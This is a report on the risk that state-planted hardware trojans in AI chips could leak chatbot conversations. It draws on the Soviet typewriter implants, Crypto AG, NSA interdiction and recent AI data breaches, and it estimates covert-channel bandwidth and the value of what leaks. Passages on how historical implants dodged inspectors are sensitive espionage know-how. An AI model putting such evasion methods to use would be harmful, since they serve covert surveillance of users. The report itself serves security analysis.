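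Few AI services could operate like the SL5 network, which has no components that the public can reach. RAND recommends the design for national security and emergency response, but says that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for most other uses. A public chatbot has to answer strangers, any of whom could be working for the spy. In the attack modelled by Brown and colleagues, the thief receives the stolen weights by posing as ordinary customers.

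That thief, however, has taken over the server, whereas a trojan in an accelerator would need other parts of the server to pass its data on, or a receiver close enough to pick it up directly. The receiver could be in a neighbouring building, and a data centre's owner has less control over who rents that building than over who enters the data centre.

Providers can also make stolen data harder to receive over the network without cutting themselves off from it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching every outgoing message to an incoming request and checking the identities of the people who send requests. A compromised machine then couldn't message an outsider who hadn't sent a request, and a spy who posed as a customer would leave account records. These checks also apply to small messages, so they could protect conversations better than a cap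 on outgoing traffic does, but they wouldn't stop a receiver that bypasses the network.

Customers with their own machines in an ordinary data centre, with an internet connection and no shielding, may be the most exposed to a trojan. Every request on those machines comes from the targeted customer, and nothing about the building rules out a receiver.

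## Have states planted listening devices in office machines before?

From about 1976 to 1984, Soviet intelligence read documents as secretaries typed them at the US embassy in Moscow and the US consulate in Leningrad. Implants inside the electric typewriters sent the keystrokes by radio to a nearby listening post. The US National Security Agency (NSA) found the implants in 1984 through a project called GUNMAN. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history the NSA has since declassified, explains how they worked and why they escaped notice for so long. The implants are the closest known precedent for a trojan that leaks AI conversations, because they copied text continuously, before encryption, and sent it out over a very slow channel.

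### Four bits per keystroke

The typewriters were IBM Selectrics. Instead of a separate metal arm for each letter, a Selectric has a ball with all the characters on its surface. The ball turns and tilts until the right character faces the paper. Six small metal arms control the ball, and each character needs a different combination of them.

The Soviets replaced these arms with non-magnetic copies with a strong magnet in the tip. When a typist pressed a key, sensors in a hollow metal bar nearby detected which magnets had moved. A circuit in the bar reduced the combination to a four-bit code and stored it. Each time it had eight codes, it sent them in one short radio burst.

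Six arms that either move or stay put can form 64 combinations, enough to distinguish all 44 character keys on a Selectric II. Four bits allow only 16 codes, so some keys had to share one. If T, B and 4 shared a code, a listener who received it just before H and E could read "the", "bhe" or "4he", and would choose "the" because it is the only word. NSA analysts used probability to work out how the Soviets probably recovered the text. The implants also missed spaces, tabs, backspaces and hyphens, because those keys don't move the ball, so the listener had to guess where words ended.

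The implant used 16 bits for four characters, slightly less than the 17.6 bits of a token number, which represents about the same amount of text. It could store only 32 bits. A word is usually counted as five keystrokes, including the space, so someone typing 60 words a minute would fill the store every two seconds, and the implant would send 16 bits a second.

Epoch AI estimates that one accelerator processes 50,000 tokens a second, about as much text as 40,000 people each typing 1.25 tokens a second. A channel of 16 bits a second could carry only about a dozen average requests a day from that chip.

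### Sixteen typewriters in eight years

The NSA found 16 implants of five successive designs. Its engineers estimated that a skilled technician could fit one in half an hour. Soviet intelligence most likely installed them while Soviet customs held the typewriters on their way to the embassy or the consulate. Investigators found no sign that an American had helped.

| Typewriters shipped | Implants | Post | Power supply |
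|---|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | 1 | Moscow | Batteries |
| April 1977 | 2 | Moscow | Batteries |
| November 1977 | 1 | Moscow | Mains |
| February 1982 | 5 | Moscow | Mains |
| January 1984 | 4 | Moscow | Mains |
| April 1977 and March 1982 | 3 | Leningrad | Batteries |

Between these dates and July 1984, the implants had at most 55 to 60 typewriter-years to collect text. If each machine produced 5,000 words a day on 250 days a year, the implants would have sent about 140 megabytes in all. A terabyte of model weights is about 7,000 times as large.

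Nobody knows how much valuable intelligence the Soviets got from the bugged typewriters. The FBI tried to find out when the 16 machines had arrived, where they had stood and who had used them, but the State Department routinely destroyed such records every two years. Maneki calls the typewriters a lucrative source for the Soviets but also says the damage was difficult to quantify. Both can be true, since the implants ran for years in buildings that held many secrets, but the first claim is inferred from the implants' location rather than from anything the Soviets are known to have learned.

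The implants seem to have been more common in the embassy's most sensitive areas, though the numbers are small. The embassy needed about 250 Selectrics, and the NSA could find only 50 replacements, so it swapped the machines in those areas first. Six of the 44 typewriters shipped back from that swap had implants, and searchers later found only seven more among all the others in the embassy. If the Soviets fitted the implants before the embassy assigned the machines to anyone, it is unclear how they managed this.

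### How the implants stayed hidden, and what gave them away

The Soviets evidently knew how American inspectors worked. They could switch the implants off by remote control when an inspection team was nearby. The radio bursts were too short for the teams' older equipment to register, and Soviet television signals in the same frequency band helped to mask them. The circuits also filtered out the harmonics that one type of American bug detector relied on.

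In 1978 inspectors came close to finding the implants when they discovered an antenna in an embassy chimney, but they never worked out what it was for. A technician who examined typewriters that year assumed that any bug would need changes to the power supply, and so x-rayed only the motor, the switch and the start capacitor. The implants of the time ran on batteries, so those parts showed no sign of them.

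Another clue was that the Soviets forbade their own staff to type classified material on electric typewriters, and shipped manual ones for that work to their embassies in diplomatic pouches.

The NSA finally made a thorough search after learning in 1983 that a friendly country had found a Soviet implant in equipment at its own embassy. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines, identifies the country as France and the equipment as a teleprinter. President Reagan approved GUNMAN in February 1984, and the NSA replaced the US embassy's communications and computing equipment under cover of an upgrade. It shipped about eleven tons of the old equipment and other material home, where some 25 people x-rayed each item and compared the images with x-rays of a clean one.

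The investigators expected to find a bug in the encryption equipment. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch and x-rayed the whole machine. The next morning, the engineers argued about whether the circuits in the x-ray were a bug, because some Selectrics had memory circuits. They decided it was a bug because the circuits were inside a metal bar. Earlier battery-powered implants needed no change to the switch, so the Soviets' move to mains power probably helped expose the operation.

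### When the spy owns the manufacturer

In February 2020 Greg Miller reported in the *Washington Post*, in a joint project with the German broadcaster ZDF, that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought Crypto AG in 1970. The Swiss company sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. Miller drew on the agencies' internal histories. The machines were rigged so that the two agencies could easily break the codes. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. By the CIA's account, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded in the 1980s came from Crypto's machines.

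Customers encrypted their messages on these machines and transmitted them as usual. The agencies intercepted the messages and could read them because the cipher was weakened. The machines didn't send anything extra, so the agencies didn't need a covert channel, which is one of the hardest parts of leaking data from an accelerator. The AI counterpart of Crypto AG would be a flaw in the encryption that protects a chatbot's web traffic, which a spy could exploit without touching the GPU.

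Owning the manufacturer didn't remove the risk of exposure either. In 1977 the company dismissed an engineer who had fixed weaknesses in Syria's machines, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic traffic. Other engineers had doubts about the ciphers. The Soviet Union and China distrusted the company's links with the West and never bought from it.

### Between the factory and the customer

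A state that doesn't control the manufacturer can tamper with equipment in transit, as the Soviets did at customs. In *No Place to Hide* (2014), the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a leaked 2010 NSA document that describes the agency doing this to servers, routers and other network equipment. NSA staff diverted shipments to a secret location, installed implants that would later contact the agency, repacked the boxes and sent them on to the target. In one case, an implant made contact several months later. Photographs with the document appeared to show staff opening a box from Cisco, the American network company. Cisco's chief executive then complained to President Obama.

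Many such implants may have been altered software rather than added hardware. But a catalogue of NSA tools that *Der Spiegel* published in December 2013 included physical devices, among them a USB plug with a radio inside and a monitor cable that let someone with a radar unit reconstruct the picture on the screen. All of these are added to a finished machine and don't require changing the inside of a processor.

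The best-known report of spy chips in servers is much less certain. In October 2018 Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley wrote in *Bloomberg Businessweek* that Chinese operatives had added chips the size of a grain of rice to circuit boards for Supermicro, an American server company, at its subcontractors' factories in China. They reported that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that the chips gave outsiders a way into the servers. They cited 17 unnamed sources, including people in government and at the companies.

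Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the article's claims in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. Supermicro hired an outside firm, which tested samples of its boards, including types sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no malicious hardware. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security specialist quoted in the article, later said he doubted its account because it closely resembled hypothetical attacks he had described to the reporters.

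Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer one in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. Researchers have built working demonstrations of small chips that take over a server or a firewall, so the attack is possible. But in the years since the 2018 story, nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. That counts heavily against the report, at least as Bloomberg first told it, because so many machines were supposedly affected and so many people have looked.

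### What has anyone alleged about AI chips?

China has raised the question of backdoors in accelerators most directly. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export limits. The US government had agreed to let sales resume only about two weeks earlier. The regulator said American AI experts had said NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator published no circuit, test result or intercepted signal.

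NVIDIA denied that its chips had any backdoor. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they contained no kill switches or spyware, and argued that building in such features would give hackers a weakness to exploit. A manufacturer's denial can't settle the matter, since Crypto AG's denials were false, but neither can an accusation without evidence. Bloomberg reported that August that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Soviets' rules about typewriters are a reason to pay some attention to what a state advises its own side. China's advice could reflect a real fear of American spying or a wish to help Chinese chipmakers.

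The regulator also referred to the Chip Security Act, a bill that US Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. To catch smuggling, it would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signed message from a server at a known place. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,000 kilometres away. The exchange needs only a few bytes and no user data.

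The dispute is partly about trust. A chip has to send a message out of the data centre to prove its location, and an owner who can't inspect that message has to trust the maker about what it contains. NVIDIA opposed compulsory controls built into the hardware, but in December 2025 it announced optional monitoring software that could help locate chips. Neither that software nor the Senate bill involves a hidden circuit that copies prompts.

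Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to end up in China. Some trackers were in the packaging, and others were inside the servers. The trackers can't read what a GPU computes, but someone evidently could open a server in transit, put a device in it and send it on.

The NVIDIA espionage controversy of late 2026 concerns people and sales. According to ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026), the *New York Times* reported in October that US intelligence officials believed an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was passing information to Beijing. The executive was close to NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China's foreign ministry called the report baseless. NVIDIA's board opened an investigation on 8 November, saying it had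 no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. Huang told Congress on 1 December that he had never given the executive confidential information (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*).

Congress has mostly asked where NVIDIA's chips went. *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Republican committee chairmen demanded answers about smuggling and the diversion of NVIDIA products to the Chinese military. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) covers the Senate hearing on 3 December, which was about oversight of export controls. Huang maintains that Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national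 security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

None of these public allegations involves altered silicon. The chips were supposedly going to China, whereas a Chinese trojan would have to get into chips bound for American or European data centres. Inside information could still help an attacker, who could use delivery schedules to swap parts in transit or design files to change a circuit. But the executive worked for a customer, and NVIDIA says such customers receive only ordinary business information, according to Euronews' *China rejects report of spy plot targeting Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026).

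### From a typewriter to an accelerator

It is easy to show that states have a motive to plant such devices. The Soviet Union designed five generations of implant to collect text from sixteen typewriters, and the CIA helped run the cipher company Crypto AG for nearly half a century. These cases also weaken any argument that AI chips must be clean because nobody has found a trojan in one. A technician x-rayed typewriters at the embassy in 1978 and missed the implants, and Crypto AG's customers kept buying its machines for decades.

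The methods carry over less well. A Soviet technician could open a Selectric and replace some metal parts. NVIDIA's H100 has about 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon, and nobody can open that in a customs shed and add a circuit. An attacker has to make the change during design or manufacture, and it then has to survive the work of many engineers who don't know about it. A trojan in a GPU would also have to keep working as the software changes every few weeks, whereas a Selectric moved the same six arms in the same way for as long as it was in use.

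The states best placed to alter a chip are probably those with power over the companies that design and make it. For NVIDIA's most advanced chips, those are mainly the United States, where NVIDIA is based, and Taiwan, where the chips are made. China's suspicion of American chips is therefore reasonable as a general precaution, even without evidence of a backdoor. China has far less access to the design and manufacture of these chips, but its factories make many other server parts. A Chinese operation would more plausibly start with one of those parts, as in the disputed Supermicro story, and would then have to capture the data from outside the GPU.

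The closest parallel to the embassy would be an organisation that ships its own AI servers to an office in a hostile country. The host state would handle the crates at customs and could put a receiver in the building next door. Its technicians would still have only half an hour to tamper with a circuit board or a power supply, and they could not alter the inside of the chip.

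## What would AI users' prompts and outputs be worth to a foreign state?

Most of what people type into a public chatbot would be of little interest to a foreign state, unlike the mostly official business typed on an embassy typewriter. In 2025, OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard published a study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. Most were about everyday tasks, such as looking for information and practical guidance, according to OpenAI. Only 27% of messages in June 2025 were about work, down from about 47% a year earlier, and writing accounted for 40% of the work messages, Gizmodo reported. Programming made up 4.2% of all messages, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, according to the United Nations University.

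Those shares are small, but ChatGPT was handling more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so people were sending it roughly 48 million a day about their relationships and feelings.

The mix varies between services. Coding made up 33% of work-related conversations with Anthropic's Claude, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*. ChatGPT's 4.2% is a share of all messages, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a trojan in the chips that run Claude would probably collect far more source code than one in the chips that run ChatGPT.

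### What workers paste in

Most estimates of how much confidential material workers give to chatbots come from companies that sell software to prevent this, so the estimates may be too high. Harmonic Security examined tens of thousands of workplace prompts from 2024 and found sensitive information in 8.5% of them, mostly about customers and employees, according to Security Boulevard's *Almost 10% of GenAI Prompts Include Sensitive Data* (2025). LayerX, another security company, counted conversations in 2026. It found financial data in 0.96% of them and technical details, such as access keys and network addresses, in 0.94%, according to PPC Land.

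*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) gives a figure of similar size for recorded sessions with an AI agent for security work. Of these sessions, 1,758 (0.76%) included the names of internal machines or similar identifiers. Some users also pasted in whole files of access keys with a short instruction, such as to carry on from a failed run. These users worked on security and might be expected to take more care than most.

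Surveys give much higher numbers because they count people instead of messages, so someone who shares sensitive information once a year could give the same answer as someone who does it every hour. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, and the company CybSafe polled 6,500 people in seven countries, and 43% said they shared sensitive workplace information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

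The share of messages is more useful to a spy. Suppose a company has its own AI machines, its staff use them as LayerX's customers do, and a trojan sends out 780 requests a day. About seven of those would contain financial data and about seven technical details. The company's heaviest users would probably supply most of them, even if the trojan picked requests at random. Akamai, drawing on LayerX's data, reports that a small group of people has far more conversations than everyone else and is also more likely to upload files and share business information.

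### What the US government sends

The US Defense Department launched a chatbot platform called GenAI.mil in December 2025. By May 2026, its 1.3 million users had sent more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). Users can upload files, and the platform keeps their chat histories.

In September a senior official said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026). The official said that about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the current administration. The day after Harper's article, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that higher figure from the Pentagon's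 top AI official. The 1.7 million was presumably out of date, since the number of people who have ever used the platform can't be smaller than the number who used it in one week.

GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August. Staff may use these two for "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not classified, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Pentagon calls this Impact Level 5. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 covers secret data and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

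In May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA, to put their AI on classified (Level 6 and Level 7) networks, but it gave no dates. Claude was already in use on classified networks through Maven, a military software system from Palantir. In September the official Harper quoted still described the wider spread of frontier models to secret and top-secret networks as a plan.

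The department keeps its classified systems apart from the internet, so the most valuable prompts will be on the networks that are hardest to get data out of. A trojan could more easily leak prompts from unclassified work. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a person familiar with the military's use of OpenAI's models, who said most military work is unclassified and is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. A spy would learn very little from a single order for cold-weather fuel additives, but a few hundred orders might show which units were preparing to move, and where.

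Civilian agencies use chatbots too. CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in April that the agency would add AI "coworkers" to its analysts' software to help draft key judgments and flag trends, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to produce an intelligence report for the first time.

Officials also use public AI services. US Senator Grassley (2026) wrote to the acting head of CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, about a Politico story that the acting head had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The documents weren't classified. CISA replied that its chief had permission and that the use was "short-term and limited", MeriTalk reported. If the head of a cybersecurity agency used a public chatbot for such work, less cautious officials presumably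 do too.

### What a spy could learn

A chat in which someone drafts a document can show what an organisation considered and rejected as well as what it decided, and a spy could read it before the document is finished. Suppose a trade negotiator asks a chatbot to tone down a paragraph admitting that the government would settle for half of what it is asking. If the other side read that prompt, it would know how little it had to concede before the talks began. Companies' prompts can expose similar plans. Harmonic found prompts about mergers and financial modelling, according to Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* (2025).

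Intelligence officers also reveal what they don't know through the questions they ask. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes accounts that had broken the company's rules, including some that its investigators linked to Chinese state security. From the requests to Claude, the investigators learned that a local security bureau wanted the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, which activists it was watching, and how it formatted its daily briefings. They also found a manual the bureau had written on using AI for this work. In a separate operation, a user mentioned being an information security officer for the Chinese state.

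A foreign intelligence service with the same prompts would have learned much of this, but with more difficulty, because a trojan in a shared chip would supply fragments without showing which account or session they came from. Anthropic could see which account sent each request and connect one session to the next.

Access keys and passwords take up the least space. A typical key is about a hundred characters long, so a channel of one kilobit a second could send it in about a second. Anthropic describes criminals who started with one stolen developer token (a kind of password for software, not the kind of token a model reads) and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. Others in the same group used a stolen AI access key for roughly three weeks to attack more organisations.

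Chatbots receive such keys even when nobody types them in. AI agents use outside tools, often through small programs called MCP servers, and many of these tools require a password or key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed ones, which keep working until someone changes them. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) explains that if a tool prints a key in its output, the key becomes part of the text the model reads. The key would then pass through the accelerator like any other text.

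The agent, rather than the user, decides which documents to open and therefore what the chip receives. *CI-Work* (2026), which tests whether office agents keep confidential information to themselves, includes board minutes, merger targets, legal records and misconduct investigations. Its researchers chose that mix, so it doesn't show how often real agents open such files. But a company that wants an agent to prepare for a board meeting has to let it read the board papers. The Pentagon's staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents by May, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. A trojan sending one kilobit a second would take about an hour to leak a long agent session of 200,000 tokens.

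Espionage groups already target trade secrets. A Russian group described in Anthropic's report copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It spent several days reverse-engineering the software and recovered the system's design, parts list and suppliers, along with details of an unannounced product. The group got all this by breaking into ordinary computers, but an engineer who used a chatbot to find bugs in the same software would send much of it through an accelerator, a few files at a time.

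### Material for pressure

Spies also want to know who might be open to recruitment or blackmail. In another of Anthropic's cases, an operation aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to sort messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, looking for Uyghurs in Syria who might be vulnerable because of money trouble, separation from family or disillusionment. It singled out people whose relatives were still in Xinjiang, within reach of the Chinese authorities. People tell chatbots about these same subjects. *Chatbot Honeypot*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, warned that companion chatbots would collect blackmail material on people with access to state secrets.

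People can reveal a lot about themselves without stating it. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had a model play each person in a conversation with a chatbot, telling the model to treat personal information as private by default. A separate model then read each conversation and tried to infer 21 facts about the person, such as age, occupation and medication use.

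It could infer 33% to 41% of each profile. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. All but one of the conversations revealed at least one sensitive fact about mental health. A model working from a written profile may drop more hints than a real person would, although Wang and colleagues found that their conversations disclosed about as much overall as real counselling transcripts. The facts also describe a person without naming them, and a spy would need a name, or enough detail to work one out, to put pressure on that person.

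### Hidden reasoning and system prompts

A state that wanted to help its own AI companies would look for the models' hidden reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers often show users only a summary of it. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full text. The chip produces this reasoning one token at a time, like the rest of the output, so a trojan could copy it.

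A rival developer could use the hidden reasoning for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The rival can already get ordinary answers by becoming a customer, so a trojan would add only the reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train smaller models to imitate its R1 model. At 5,000 tokens each, that many examples would total 4 billion tokens. One chip sending one kilobit a second would need more than two years to send them, but 100 chips could do it in just over a week.

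Fewer examples may be enough if they are well chosen. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved a model's mathematics by training it on 1,000 examples of another model's reasoning, which they selected from 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. A trojan in one chip could send 1,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each in about a day, but they would come from whatever users happened to ask.

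System prompts, the instructions that a company puts at the start of every conversation, are probably worth less. A spy needs only one copy, and users have often gotten chatbots to reveal them. The instructions for a company's internal agents could be more interesting, since they may describe how the company prices its products or approves payments, and some contain access keys.

### How long the information stays useful

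A state that steals a model's weights can run the model in private, remove its safeguards and study how it works, and each further use takes only computing time. But newer models soon make the stolen one less valuable, so if the theft is slow, few people might still want the model by the time it is complete.

A foreign state can learn about people and plans from users' conversations, and some of that knowledge stays useful much longer than the rest. The lifetimes in the table below are rough judgements, and the sizes assume 17.6 bits per token.

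| What the spy gets | Approximate size | How long it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| An access key | 0.1 kB | Until someone changes it |
| An analyst's question | Under 1 kB | Days, or years if it reveals a lasting gap in knowledge |
| A draft negotiating position | 14 kB | Until the talks end |
| Source code for a product | 220 kB | Months to years |
| A confession of debt, illness or an affair | A few kB | Possibly decades |
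| 800,000 examples of hidden reasoning | 9 GB | Until better models appear |
| The weights of a large model | 1 TB | Months to a few years |

A channel of one kilobit a second could deliver an average request in under two minutes, so a foreign state could use the information before a meeting the next morning. Some material would become more valuable with time. For example, a 22-year-old lieutenant who tells a chatbot about gambling debts is of little interest now, but could be a colonel in twenty years.

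Even a large collection of conversations can be smaller than one model. If the 57 million prompts sent to GenAI.mil by May were as long as the average request on Nixon and colleagues' platform, they would take up about 785 gigabytes when stored as token numbers. An intelligence service would surely value five months of the US military's questions more than a terabyte of weights for a model that a competitor might surpass by the summer, though an AI company that was years behind might prefer the weights.

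A random sample of conversations might contain nothing the state wanted, whereas a complete set of model weights is useful to anyone who can run it.

### Who would read it all?

Spies who collected text in bulk used to need people to read it. A single compromised chip leaking one kilobit a second would supply about 4.9 million tokens a day, or roughly 3.7 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the spy would need about 30 full-time readers for each chip. If the chip ran a public service, those readers would spend most of their time on everyday material such as recipes and homework.

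A language model can now do the first reading. At Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 tokens a second, one accelerator could read the day's 4.9 million tokens in about 100 seconds. Even if a trojan copied everything that passed through its chip, the spy would need only about one chip to read it. A smaller model could filter out irrelevant text, such as recipes, with much less compute.

Governments already use AI assistants for intelligence work. Anthropic reported in September that a Chinese unit collecting intelligence on religious affairs had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used Claude to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhist groups and the leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church. Claude translated and summarised material in several languages and put it into standard files, each with an entry for anything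 the state could use as leverage over the person. One operator ran four such lines of work at once.

Anthropic can see what users send to Claude but not what happens inside a Chinese government office, so its account of the old staffing is harder to check than its account of the work. Many of the thousands of investigations a month may also be poor. But other cases in the report suggest the same change. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts to monitor. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group analysed about 52,000 messages from private conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Stolen chatbot conversations would be similar material for this kind of analysis.

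Anthropic banned the accounts, but a state can do the same work with models on its own computers. The surveillance system that a consultant built for Mali's intelligence service with Claude's help uses local models to write its reports on people. In the Axios article *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said that other banned users had moved to open-source models, and that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

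In 2024 American officials insisted that generative AI would never replace human analysts, according to Fortune (2024). The CIA's Ellis took a similar position in April, saying that AI would not do analysts' thinking for them, but expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. AI now does much of the reading, but people still have to decide what to believe.

Stolen prompts would be particularly hard to verify. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said in 2024 that analysts must be able to say with certainty where information came from. A fragment from a trojan comes without an author or date, and it may not be true. People test chatbots with made-up cases, ask questions on behalf of friends and write fiction, so a spy agency's software would sometimes mistake a thriller writer for a terrorist. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026), a study of privacy risk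 in real conversations, needed a special version of its software to separate what users said about themselves from what they said about invented characters.

### People the spy wasn't looking for

Most people in a random sample would be of no interest to the spy, but the spy would still have their conversations. If 1.9% of requests were about relationships and personal reflection, as on ChatGPT, a trojan sending 780 requests a day from one chip would take about 5,400 private conversations, or parts of them, each year.

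Many users would object to a leak even if it had no further consequences. In a survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), people rated chatbot conversations about as sensitive as their browsing history, but still discussed delicate subjects with ChatGPT. They also reported less sexual role-play than studies of actual conversations have found, which suggests that some were reluctant to admit to everything they typed.

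The harm extends to people who have never used a chatbot. *Whistledown* (2025) describes prompts in which users discuss colleagues, friends or partners by name, often to get advice about a quarrel. An employer may also paste job applications into a chatbot. The applicants didn't choose the service and may not know that it received their details.

For most users, a foreign state's copy of their chats would probably have no practical effect. The danger is greatest for people the state can reach, such as exiles, religious minorities and anyone with family in the country. They would also be harmed by the state's mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' test, software guessed facts about people correctly three times out of four. A security service might act on a wrong guess without telling the person why.

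The victims would also be unlikely to find out. A provider can warn its customers only about thefts it knows of, and its logs wouldn't record what a hidden circuit had copied. Deleting a conversation from the provider's records wouldn't delete the spy's copy.

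## Why would a spy use a chip when other routes are easier?

A state that wants people's conversations with chatbots can get many of them without tampering with a chip. Providers store copies, users read and write the text in a browser, and an encrypted version crosses public networks. A trojan makes sense only for text that the state can't get from any of these places, or can't keep getting for long.

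### Ordering the provider to hand it over

Governments can order companies to hand over stored chats. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that US investigators need a warrant for this because the law treats prompts and replies as the contents of communications. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75, covering 84 accounts, and supplied data in 62 cases, while Anthropic received two, covering eight accounts. The count of 75 leaves out national security letters and requests under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which an intelligence agency would be more likely to use.

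These numbers are tiny, but one order can produce a named person's whole stored history, which a trojan in a shared chip could hardly do. Investigators can also start from a prompt and work back to the person. Stanford CIS (2025) describes the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. The administrator of several child-abuse sites mentioned his ChatGPT prompts while chatting with an undercover agent, and the government used those prompts to ask OpenAI who had typed them. A trojan can't search old conversations because it can access only the data passing through the chip.

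A legal order takes little more than a lawyer's time to obtain. But the provider knows about it and may contest it, and a court may later unseal it. A government with no power over the provider would have to ask the provider's own government for help, which would reveal whom it was interested in.

Chinese law requires companies operating in China to provide data when the government asks. In a Reuters interview carried by Taipei Times (2025), an unnamed US official alleged that DeepSeek was already sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. This allegation is hard to check.

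Legal orders don't help a spy if the provider kept nothing. During the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to keep consumer chats indefinitely. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The order didn't affect business customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or answers. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Willison that it had no stored data for the order to cover.

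The United States has less need for a trojan because it can already compel the largest American AI companies to hand over users' data. It would gain more from a trojan in machines that foreign organisations own and run themselves.

### Taking it from the provider's servers

A spy without legal power can break in. From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million test prompts to AI services, each containing a web address and an access key that existed nowhere else. If anyone tried a key, Dragos could tell which prompt they had read. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported that intruders had got into three providers.

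*Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026) reports that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, in late October, the intruders took a couple of hundred keys. Some were in requests the service had refused before any model ran, so a trojan in the accelerator would have missed them.

At two of the providers, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention. Moore said, "A privacy flag doesn’t help when the attacker is already inside" (quoted in Constantin, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, 2026). After the report, a company that forwards requests to many providers dropped three of them and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 of its listed services (OpenRouter, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*, 2026).

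The thieves often tried the keys within hours, which is how Dragos caught them. This method would not have caught a state that read the text without trying the keys, so the test may have missed quieter breaches.

Sometimes a spy could get chat logs without breaking in, because a company has left them exposed online. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reported that 302.ai, a service offering access to many models, had left 17.6 million files exposed in online storage, including more than 144,000 chat logs. A trojan sending 780 requests a day would need six months to send that many logs, counting each log as one request. Nobody has confirmed that a thief found the files.

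Users may not know which company's storage could leak their chats. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses. The breach exposed the chats of people using Notion, a note-taking and document service.

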